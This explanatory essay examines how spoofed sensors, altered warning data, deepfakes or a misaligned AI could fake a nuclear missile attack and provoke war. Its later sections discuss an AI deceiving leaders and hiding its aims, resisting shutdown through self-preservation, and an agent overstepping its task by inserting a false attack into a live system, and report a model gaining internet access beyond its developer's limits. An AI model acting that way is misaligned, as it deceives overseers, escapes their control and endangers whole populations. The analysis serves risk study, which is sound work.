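There is no publicly known case of anyone deliberately making a nuclear-armed state's warning system show a false missile attack, but the fear is an old one. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into an American nuclear command system and nearly starts a war. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on war games, the film prompted the Reagan administration to conduct a major review of the real system's digital weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2018 report *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* describes scenarios it presents as credible, in which a cyberattack causes a false warning that leads to a launch.

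A fake attack would have to go undetected for longer than past errors did. On Blair's timetable, a fake Russian attack would have to go undetected from the first satellite report to the president's deadline, which is about sixteen minutes, or about nine for a fake submarine attack. In November 1979, officers took less than six minutes to recognise that test data did not show a real attack, and in June 1980 NORAD took about three to report that no sensor had detected anything. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that people can recognise false missiles once they fail to arrive. No forgery can produce nuclear explosions, so a state that waits for explosions before retaliating has little to fear from a fake attack.

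A forger could try to deceive the sensors from outside, alter the data after they have collected it, or support an ambiguous alarm with false evidence.

### Deceiving the sensors

Armed forces have been deceiving radar since the Second World War. On the night before D-Day, British bombers dropped strips of metal foil over the Channel so that German radars would show invasion fleets heading for coast well away from the landing beaches. The Allies had already bombed most of the coastal radars but left some working so that the Germans would see the fake fleets.

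In a more recent and less clear case, in April 2018, Syrian air defences fired at an attack that was not happening, a few days after American, British and French missiles had struck the country. Reuters quoted a commander on the Syrian side who blamed an electronic attack by Israel and the United States. Nobody has confirmed this, and nervous crews may instead have misread their screens.

The clearest examples come from navigation and shipping. In 2013 a University of Texas team, with the owner's permission, drew a yacht off course by feeding its receiver false GPS signals, and no alarm sounded on the bridge. In 2017 GPS wrongly placed at least twenty ships in the Black Sea at an airport. In June 2021, during a tense period, public ship-tracking services showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Someone had faked this provocative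 movement, but a live webcam independent of the tracking system showed both ships in port in Odesa.

These forgeries worked because the equipment accepts incoming messages without verifying them. Civilian GPS signals carry little proof of where they come from, and the ship-tracking system relies on each ship to broadcast its own position. Early-warning sensors are harder to deceive because they measure something physical. To fool an infrared satellite from outside, a forger would need heat sources that resembled rocket engines, appeared in plausible places inside the supposed attacker's territory, moved as missiles do, and looked right to every satellite with a view of the area. The sunlight on clouds in 1983 was only a poor imitation of a missile launch.

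A fake attack that appeared only on radar would be weak evidence for American officers. Satellites should have detected the heat of a real attack around ten minutes earlier, so the lack of a detection would be evidence against one. If satellites missed one real mass launch in a thousand (an invented figure), the lack of a detection would cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of about a thousand. A forger could produce the heat by launching real rockets, but the satellites would also record where the rockets came from. The danger would then be that officers misread a real launch, as with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

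This protection depends on good satellites. If Postol is right that Russia cannot count on its satellites to detect missiles launched from American submarines, Russian officers would have no reason to doubt a radar warning just because the satellites had detected nothing. The same fake radar picture could therefore be much more convincing in Moscow than in Washington.

A fake in the satellite data alone would be more dangerous for the United States, at least at first. The lack of any radar detection would not be evidence of a false alarm until ten to fifteen minutes after the supposed launch, which might be only two minutes before the president's deadline.

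### Altering the data behind the sensors

Someone who could change the data on its way to the warning staff would not have to imitate a rocket's heat or a radar echo. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly developed to destroy centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. As Acton describes, it also fed falsely reassuring readings to the plant's monitoring equipment so that the operators would not discover why the centrifuges were failing. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, and the software reportedly got in on a portable drive. A fake attack would have to invent an event rather than hide one, but it would also rely on operators believing their displays.

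Acton considers this ability to feed false information to decision-makers a major difference between cyber weapons and other weapons. Bombing a radar deprives the enemy of data but also reveals that an attack has begun, whereas a well-designed intrusion can leave the system appearing to work. How soon anyone would notice depends on where the false data enters.

| Where the false attack appears | What would contradict it |
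|---|---|
| One radar | Satellites that detected no launch, and any other radar that covers the same path |
| The satellite data | Radars that detect nothing, but only after ten to fifteen minutes |
| The combined display at one command centre | Direct sensor feeds and the displays at other centres, as in 1979 and 1980 |
| Software that every centre uses to read and combine the data | No screen; only staff at the sensor sites, or warheads that never arrive |

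Shared software is the most serious worry because a single intrusion could defeat the independent cross-check between satellites and radar. An intruder in the software that reads both could create fake satellite detections and radar tracks that match in time, place and number, which would look like confirmation to an officer. A direct feed from the sensors, which exposed the error in 1979, would help only if different software processed it.

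Producing a realistic attack would be the easier part, since NORAD's own test software did it in 1979. Command centres also have sensible reasons to share software. One combined picture is quicker to read in an emergency, and a single program is cheaper to maintain than several. But each time engineers merge programs, they remove a place where a mismatch might have appeared. Governments do not publish how much software their warning centres share, so outsiders cannot tell how close any real system is to the last row of the table.

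### What stands in an intruder's way

Reaching that software would be very difficult. Acton thinks the networks for nuclear operations are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but adds that technical experts broadly agree perfect security is impossible. Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities" and virtual or physical access to closed networks.

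Even after getting in, an attacker would need software that worked as intended. Sophisticated malicious software generally has to fit its target closely, and Acton explains that attackers usually cannot test it to learn what it will do. They can run simulations, but these are only as good as their intelligence about the target. An attacker who misunderstood one detail might produce the kind of nonsense that officers saw in June 1980. The attempt would also alert the defenders, who could then clean the network and close the way in. An attacker might therefore get only one try, although undetected software could be left in place until a suitable crisis.

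Staff can also check a warning without using the display, such as by telephoning a radar site and asking what its crew sees. A forger would have to deceive the crew too, or cut the line and hope that staff would take the silence as part of the attack.

Old equipment gives some accidental protection against hacking. Part of the American nuclear communications system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Few outsiders understand such old machines, and many of the machines have no links to modern networks. But spare parts and experienced engineers become scarce, and the United States is now replacing much of this equipment. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, considers the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) a pressing concern because the system increasingly uses digital technology for efficiency and reliability.

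Even a network with no internet connection needs new software and parts from outside, which could be compromised. Unal and Lewis (2018) examined these risks for Chatham House in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. According to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*, the common problems they identified were human error, system failures, design flaws and supply chain weaknesses. Unal and Lewis warned that successful spoofing could "hijack decision-making".

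A supply-chain attack has already reached part of the American nuclear establishment. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used software from SolarWinds. The victims included the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, but the Energy Department reported that the code had reached only business networks. Testers have also found serious weaknesses in military equipment. Congressional auditors reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers, often using fairly simple tools, had found such weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined over five years. The auditors did not name the systems, so their report doesn't show whether missile warning systems were any better protected.

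Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their own country's nuclear command systems are to cyber attack. Acton quotes three, including a former general in the missile forces, who think the systems are so isolated that they are "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks". Another influential Russian scholar calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. According to news reports, Russia has created cyber defence units for its nuclear forces, which suggests its military does not rely on isolation alone.

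Andrew Futter, a British nuclear weapons specialist and author of *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?* (2016), distinguishes attacks that would disable nuclear weapons from attacks that would cause their use. Governments have an interest in disabling an enemy's weapons, so their most expensive cyber programmes probably concentrate on blinding the enemy or cutting its communications. Tools for shutting down a warning system could not necessarily make it show a believable attack.

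### Forging the context

A leader is more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, so forged evidence of a crisis could make a false alarm more convincing without anyone interfering with a sensor. One of the 32 experts interviewed for NTI in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." In the earlier invented example, a satellite alarm had a 0.1% chance of being real in peacetime and a 50% chance in a severe crisis. If forged reports persuaded a president in peacetime that a severe crisis had begun, the same alarm would seem 500 times more likely to be real.

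Erin Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2025, begins with Petrov and argues that the potential for nuclear accidents is still as high as it was during the Cold War. A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has generated to imitate a real person or event. The central concern, as the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media summarises it in *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, is that combining automated early warning with AI that can generate convincing fakes could lead to fatal mistakes at the moment of decision.

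A deepfake cannot put a missile on NORAD's screens. A fake video of a launch would appear on television or a phone, while the sensors detected nothing. To help cause a war, the forgery would have to reach people the president trusts, fit what they already know, and go unexposed until they had acted on it. Once an alarm has begun, the people in the emergency conference have a few minutes, a script and secure lines to colleagues whose voices they know, so they are unlikely to watch videos. Forged evidence would probably do more harm in the hours or days before an alarm, by convincing them that the other side was preparing to attack.

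Several past forgeries show that this is possible, though none came close to starting a nuclear war. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. He was responding to an invented news story in which Israel threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The story named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister. Asif was reacting in public and had time to be corrected, but the story had still drawn a nuclear threat from a senior official, even though it was crude and written without AI.

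In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. This was closer to the kind of campaign that Dumbacher fears. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in the campaign, and that it risked a war between Russia and NATO. Slovenia's government recognised one of the Russian foreign ministry's photographs as its own old picture of smoke detectors, and international inspectors found no sign of the alleged work in Ukraine. But the inspections took days, and there would not be that much time after a missile alarm.

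In mid-2025 an impostor posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, sent AI-generated voice and text messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials described the attempt as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. Shaw and colleagues interviewed an expert who worried about this kind of deception and expected fake recordings of trusted people to reach a leader over insecure channels. Calling the person back on an official line would expose most such fakes, if there were time.

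The same experts thought an adversary might also use forgery to make the president doubt a true warning, or doubt that American forces were ready or loyal. Several of them worried about "good decisions based on bad information". In the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herbert Lin describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals by which nuclear states show their intentions. These interviews and scenarios show what experts consider plausible, but they give no basis for estimating how often such deception would work.

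### What AI has changed by late 2026

Anyone breaking into a warning system would need to find flaws in its software, and AI has become much better at this within a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks from start to finish. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test.

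KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and eighteen minutes. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They also did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and writing their own tools.

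Real attackers are using AI too, although the public evidence about them is less impressive than the test results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described their methods in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions largely by themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that these agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents' activity on a network was so conspicuous that defenders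 could easily detect it, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

As late as 22 September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. But on 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been under way since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. (The notice uses "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) The FBI did not identify the agencies or the attackers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US civilian cyber agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools,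 including at federal civilian agencies.

AI also makes it easier to forge supporting evidence for a false attack. A set of fakes, such as a minister's voice, a photograph of a missile base and a dozen eyewitness reports, is most persuasive when its parts agree. People could produce such a set before, but it took a team with several languages and specialist skills, and each extra item was another chance to make a mistake. A model can generate many versions from one outline and check them against each other. Many forgeries would still be exposed if there were a few hours to check them against satellite images and with foreign embassies and the people in the recordings.

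### Does this reach isolated military networks?

Neither the NCSC's statement nor the FBI's warning is evidence that AI can break into a nuclear warning system. The FBI addressed its advice mainly to organisations with internet-exposed applications, cloud services and links to suppliers, and the NCSC was describing attacks through familiar weaknesses. Attackers choose targets they can reach, so a rise in successful attacks is a poor guide to the security of networks they cannot reach. The absence of reported break-ins at warning centres is only weak evidence that they are secure, since a government might keep a break-in secret or fail to notice it.

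The Zero Energy result has similar limits. Nobody was defending the simulated network while the models attacked it, and a misconfiguration gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC cautioned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks.

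Some of the advantages the NCSC described would also shrink against an isolated system. An agent that learns from its failures has to be able to try repeatedly and see the results. Against a network with no outside connection, it may get no response at all, and an easily detected attempt could reveal the whole operation. Speed matters less when the slow part is getting a person or equipment inside a guarded building.

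AI could still help with other parts of the work. A military supplier's office network is much more like the networks in these tests than a missile warning centre's is, and an intruder in the supplier's network might learn how the warning software works. A model could also search stolen software for flaws faster than a human team. Unal's 2018 judgement that such an attack needs the abilities of a state therefore looks less secure. The NCSC now considers cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027. Finding flaws is becoming cheaper, but physical access and inside knowledge of a secret system remain hard to get. Saving a few hundred dollars, or even a few million, would make little difference to a major intelligence agency, but it would matter more to smaller states and private groups,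 if any of them had a reason to try.

### The same AI in the defenders' hands

Defenders can use these models too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Horne's colleague Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defence is not yet reliable enough for organisations to give it as much freedom as attackers give their own tools.

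That imbalance may be smaller for nuclear warning systems than for an ordinary company's network. The military can require access to the source code of its warning software and have AI search it for flaws for months before putting the software into service. An outside attacker has to steal the code or work without it. But engineers cannot rush a fix to a warning system as they would to an office network, because a faulty update might stop the system from detecting a real attack or cause a false alarm without any attacker.

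Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warning first among the benefits that new technology could bring. Software could, for example, compare each sensor's original data with the combined picture and alert the staff when they differ. It could make this comparison continuously, whereas people had to make it themselves in June 1980. But the software would have to receive the original data by a separate route, because if it read data that an intruder had already altered, it would find that everything matched.

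## Would an AI, or a third party, have reason to start a nuclear war?

Deceiving a warning centre would be slow and risky, so anyone who tried would need a strong reason. The possible culprits are a nuclear-armed rival, a third state or armed group that wants two other states to fight, and a misaligned AI acting alone. An AI could also do the technical work for a government or armed group, but the motive would then be theirs.

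### A nuclear rival

If Russia faked a Russian attack on American warning screens and the president believed it, American missiles would be on their way to Russia within minutes. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits deterrence with preventing total war between the superpowers, because an attacker could expect the other side to destroy it in a second strike. A country that faked its own attack would provoke the same retaliation without having destroyed anything first. Even a real surprise attack would make more sense, since it might hit some of the American missile silos.

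AI could weaken deterrence by making a first strike more likely to succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-based military intelligence could make it much easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match the most competent people at any mental task.) But a rival planning such a strike would want the enemy's warning screens to stay empty for as long as possible, because a false alarm would send crews to their aircraft and get the president on the phone.

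A rival might still benefit from a false alarm that nobody believed. It could study the response, or cause so many alarms that staff began to ignore them, a possibility that worried Harold Brown in 1980. Each false alarm would carry some risk that the other side believed it. That risk may be growing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of an AI-assisted first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

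The calculation is different for a faction that wants its own country to go to war. Officers inside a warning centre could fake an attack on their own side, and might already have the access that a foreign hacker would struggle to get. But they would still be in a country about to suffer nuclear retaliation.

### Catalytic war

A third party that deliberately sets off a war between two other states might hope to avoid retaliation altogether. Such a war is called catalytic, after the chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. Strategists called the wider problem of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries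 the "nth-country problem".

Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach* imagined something similar. The strategist Thomas Schelling retold its plot in his essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine. After American and British threats against Egypt, Egypt bombs Washington. Someone has to decide within minutes how to respond, and the United States retaliates against Russia, which had not attacked it. China then takes the opportunity to destroy what is left of Russia. Schelling thought the story might make war "too easy", because it combined false alarms, misunderstandings and a new nuclear power with two large countries that were planning a war anyway.

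Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many strategists considered catalytic war unworkable. The third party would have needed a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it that made the victim blame the wrong country. This became even harder once satellites and radars could show where a missile came from. A government caught trying this could expect to be destroyed.

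James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, revived the idea because a third party may no longer need a bomb. It could use a cyberattack or false information to convince one nuclear-armed state that another was about to attack. The Modern War Institute article, which summarises his work, describes three fictional scenarios:

- An armed group attacks two hostile states through their computer networks and makes each believe the other is responsible. One of them strikes first.
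- During a tense period, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The other state can't tell whether they are genuine, and its generals press for a strike.
- A government hires hackers to make a deepfake of a rival's commanders planning an attack. They leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of the country that is supposedly the target.

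All three scenarios depend on a government starting a war because of intelligence alone, with no sign of a missile in the air, which is their least convincing step. A government that suspects an attack is being prepared usually has hours or days to question its evidence, and Johnson accepts that the accused state might use a private diplomatic channel to show that the story was false. The scenarios become more plausible if the same forger can produce a false missile alarm. Johnson thinks an attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make such attacks easier.

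One real forgery came from the kind of person Johnson has in mind. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. The hoax took only a well-timed phone call, and officials discovered it before any fighting began. Leaders are still easy to reach with false material. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them.

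Few governments would have a good reason to try to start a full catalytic war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that a state might provoke a crisis between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries in the hope of benefiting. But a war between large nuclear powers would wreck world trade and might ruin harvests far from the fighting, so the third party would suffer too. It would also have to keep its role secret from the survivors, some of whom would still have nuclear weapons.

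A government might more plausibly want a smaller conflict, such as a border clash that weakened both adversaries or a quarrel that broke up an alliance. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that escalation below the nuclear threshold can still pull states towards nuclear war, so a government that used a forgery to provoke a smaller conflict could cause a nuclear war without wanting one.

Armed groups have less to lose because they may have no territory to defend, and a few have welcomed the idea of the world ending. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, preached that a nuclear Armageddon was coming. Such groups have so far lacked the skill to deceive a missile warning system, so they would gain the most from AI that makes hacking easier.

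### Why might a misaligned AI want a nuclear war?

In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, people try to switch off Skynet, an AI that controls the American nuclear arsenal. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in the United States. This is a catalytic war with an AI as the third party. The AI Frontiers article argues that such fears are misplaced because no leader would hand the launch decision to a machine. That is a good argument against the film's scenario, but an AI that faked an attack would not need to control any weapons, because it would be trying to influence a human leader's decision.

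The usual explanation for why a misaligned AI might turn against people is that, whatever it is trying to achieve, it will generally do better with more power and resources, and it will fail if someone switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might therefore try to stop depending on humans and then make sure they could never disable it. While it still needed human labour, it could secretly influence world leaders, pay people to do tasks or hack critical infrastructure. It would also have reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them.

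None of this shows that an AI would choose war. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that most conflicts do not end in war because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are competing for. He applies the bargaining model, a standard theory of why wars happen, to an AI with roughly human-level power. Each side compares a peaceful share of the available resources with what it expects to get from fighting:

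**expected value of war = chance of winning × total resources − cost of fighting**

If the two sides' expected values from war add up to less than the total, both would prefer some division of the total to war. The figures in this example are invented, and the total is 100.

| What each side believes | Cost of war to each side | AI expects from war | Humanity expects from war | Left over to make a deal |
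|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the AI a 30% chance of winning | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| The AI gives itself 70%, and humanity gives itself 80% | 20 | 50 | 60 | None |
| The same, but the war is far more destructive | 60 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

In the second row, both sides are so confident that no division can satisfy them. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. The third row shows that even two overconfident sides would usually be better off accepting almost any settlement than fighting a nuclear war, because they have so much to lose.

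A deal also has to last. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would find it hard to trust any agreement, because the AI's abilities would keep growing and it might later demand more. People who foresaw this would have a reason to shut the AI down early. An AI that expected to be shut down would have a reason to act first, and if shutdown were certain, it might accept a catastrophic war for even a small chance of survival.

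The bargaining model assumes that the AI fights humanity directly. If the AI instead tricked two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, people would suffer most of the harm and might never learn who was responsible. The AI could have three reasons to try this.

An AI might start a nuclear war to remove opposition. Governments can cut off a data centre's power, seize its computers or bomb it, and a nuclear war might destroy the governments most able to do so. An AI might also start a war to create disorder in which nobody was watching it closely. But governments at war tend to take more control of industry and electricity, and an AI could distract people without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect states in an AI race to consider sabotage or missile strikes against a competitor's data centres, so a war could put the AI's own hardware in danger.

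The AI might instead use the threat of a faked attack to bargain for its own survival or freedom. But making the threat would weaken it, because a president who knew that an AI could forge a missile attack would trust the screens less, and staff could start checking every warning by telephone. The AI also couldn't prove that it was serious by carrying out a small part of the threat, whereas an AI threatening the power grid could switch off one city's electricity. Carrying out the whole threat might kill everyone it could bargain with.

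The case that an AI would choose this particular plan comes mostly from combining these more general arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss takeover by a misaligned AI and nuclear instability as separate risks. Rendall and colleagues likewise distinguish the danger that an AI race leads to war from the danger that humanity loses control of AI.

### What would a nuclear war cost an AI?

The main reason to doubt that an AI would start a nuclear war is that killing everyone would also destroy the AI itself, as an article from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues. The article responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who has suggested that a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. The AI's computers need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Its specialised chips last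 about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step of making replacements. Engineers hold much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through experience.

An AI might learn to do all this itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practice. The AI Impacts article argues that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. The AI could persuade engineers to keep working for it, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people around the world. A commenter objects that the article overstates these difficulties because it does not seriously try to solve them from the AI's point of view.

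The argument needs some adjustment for a nuclear war, which would not suddenly kill everyone. Many engineers and some data centres would survive. The AI would need only good reason to believe that it could build a chip factory before its remaining chips wore out. However, the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and would be among the most likely targets in a large nuclear war. A war between India and Pakistan would probably spare both the AI's hardware and the American and Chinese governments that could switch it off. A war that removed the AI's most powerful opponents would therefore tend to destroy the AI's hardware too.

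Robots could change this, but *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would first need a robotic economy about as large as the present world economy, which would be difficult to hide. In the attack on humanity it describes, the AI would use nuclear weapons mainly to destroy bunkers, after engineered diseases and drones had done most of the killing. The article also suggests that quietly taking power in other countries may be more useful than fighting them later. An AI that already controlled so much would have little need to trick governments into destroying each other.

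The plan therefore makes most sense for an AI that is too weak to defeat its human opponents but can survive without much of human industry. An AI could be in that position, but only in a narrow range of circumstances. The argument is less reassuring about an AI that plans badly or has no long-term aims. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with humanity, as some human murderers do, but notes that an AI without long-term aims would have less reason to seek power.

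An AI could also cause a war without seeing any benefit in it. For example, an AI agent assigned to prove that a warning system has a security flaw might insert a realistic false attack into the live system because that would be the most convincing proof. Because its aim would be narrow and it would understand the consequences poorly, the prospect of its own losses would not deter it.

### RAND's study of extinction

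Researchers at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining how an AI might use nuclear war, diseases or climate change to kill every human, and whether it could succeed, without considering whether it would try.

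The team concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Humans are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland with radiation. The team considered engineered diseases and the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases more plausible ways to cause extinction, though still extremely difficult.

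This finding does not rule out an AI being able to start a nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report examines three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could put AI into the decision process, an AI could gain unauthorised control, or an AI could deceive the people in charge. Its examples of deception include manipulated technical data or signals, which would cover a faked missile attack.

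Vermeer's team also identified four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction. Starting a war with a false attack would require less.

| What an AI would need to cause extinction | What it would need to start a nuclear war with a false attack |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Any aim that led it to fake an attack, even by mistake |
| Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons | Access to warning data, but no control of weapons |
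| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions until it had succeeded | The ability to deceive warning staff and a leader until the launch |
| The ability to keep operating without people | Nothing comparable, unless it wanted to survive the war |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had used the wrong test, because an AI could take control without killing everyone and cause extinction later. The article gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or about 0.01%. It also notes that RAND's full report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious nuclear risks.

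The Dutch example is a fair reply on extinction, but it is a poor argument that an AI would secretly trigger a nuclear war. The Dutch surrendered because they knew who was bombing them and what would happen if they fought on. People caught in a war between two governments would not know that an AI was responsible, so they could not surrender to it. And if an AI could take control by killing so few people, it would have little reason to risk its power supply and chips in a nuclear war.

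Another RAND work, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, concludes more generally that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to calm crises down, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight provides another check. These reasons are most reassuring when leaders have time to think. A convincing false attack would leave them only minutes, and deterrence does little to restrain a leader who believes the other side has already fired.

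### What have AI models done against their developers' wishes?

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that developers cannot always keep their models within the limits they set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since run its most advanced training without live internet access. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published shortly before the pause, also mentions recent cases in which AI agents acted maliciously without anyone telling them to.

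These events make it harder to dismiss the idea of an AI acting alone, but they fall far short of a faked missile attack. A model that gets onto the internet would still have to reach missile warning networks, which are supposed to be separate from the internet. OpenAI's pause is evidence that containment can fail at a leading company, but not that the model had a goal that a war would serve.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not make humanity lose control. For that to change, models would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, avoiding oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out before OpenAI's pause, and models have improved quickly since, especially at breaking into computer networks. An AI faking an attack on its own would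 also have to hide its plan until a suitable crisis came, perhaps for months, while its developers were testing it for this kind of behaviour.

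## How else could AI threaten nuclear command and control?

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody faked an attack. An intruder might interfere with launch orders instead of warnings. A government at war might mistake damage to its radars, or hackers in its networks, for the start of a nuclear strike. It might also fear that an enemy could find its hidden weapons, or it might have too little time to think. AI plays a much larger part in some of these dangers than in others.

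### Forged and blocked orders

A forged launch order would have to pass the same checks as a real one. In the American system, according to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, an officer in the Pentagon first reads out a short challenge code, such as "Tango Delta", and the president replies with the matching code from a card called the "biscuit". Another official in the room, probably the defence secretary, must confirm that the person replying really is the president. Even a perfect AI imitation of the president's voice would fail the code check without the card. A forger who sent an order straight to the crews would still need the codes that they check and a way past the two-person rule.

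AI cannot work out a well-made secret code by reasoning. It could help an intruder steal codes or tamper with the software that checks them, but the intruder would have to break into some of the best-protected networks in the world. This is the least plausible step in the forged-order scenario, and no one is publicly known to have managed it.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, sorts the safeguards that nuclear states have developed into three types. The table's last column applies them to a false alarm.

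| Safeguard | What it does | Would it stop a president who believed a false alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders, for example through codes | No, because the order would be genuine |
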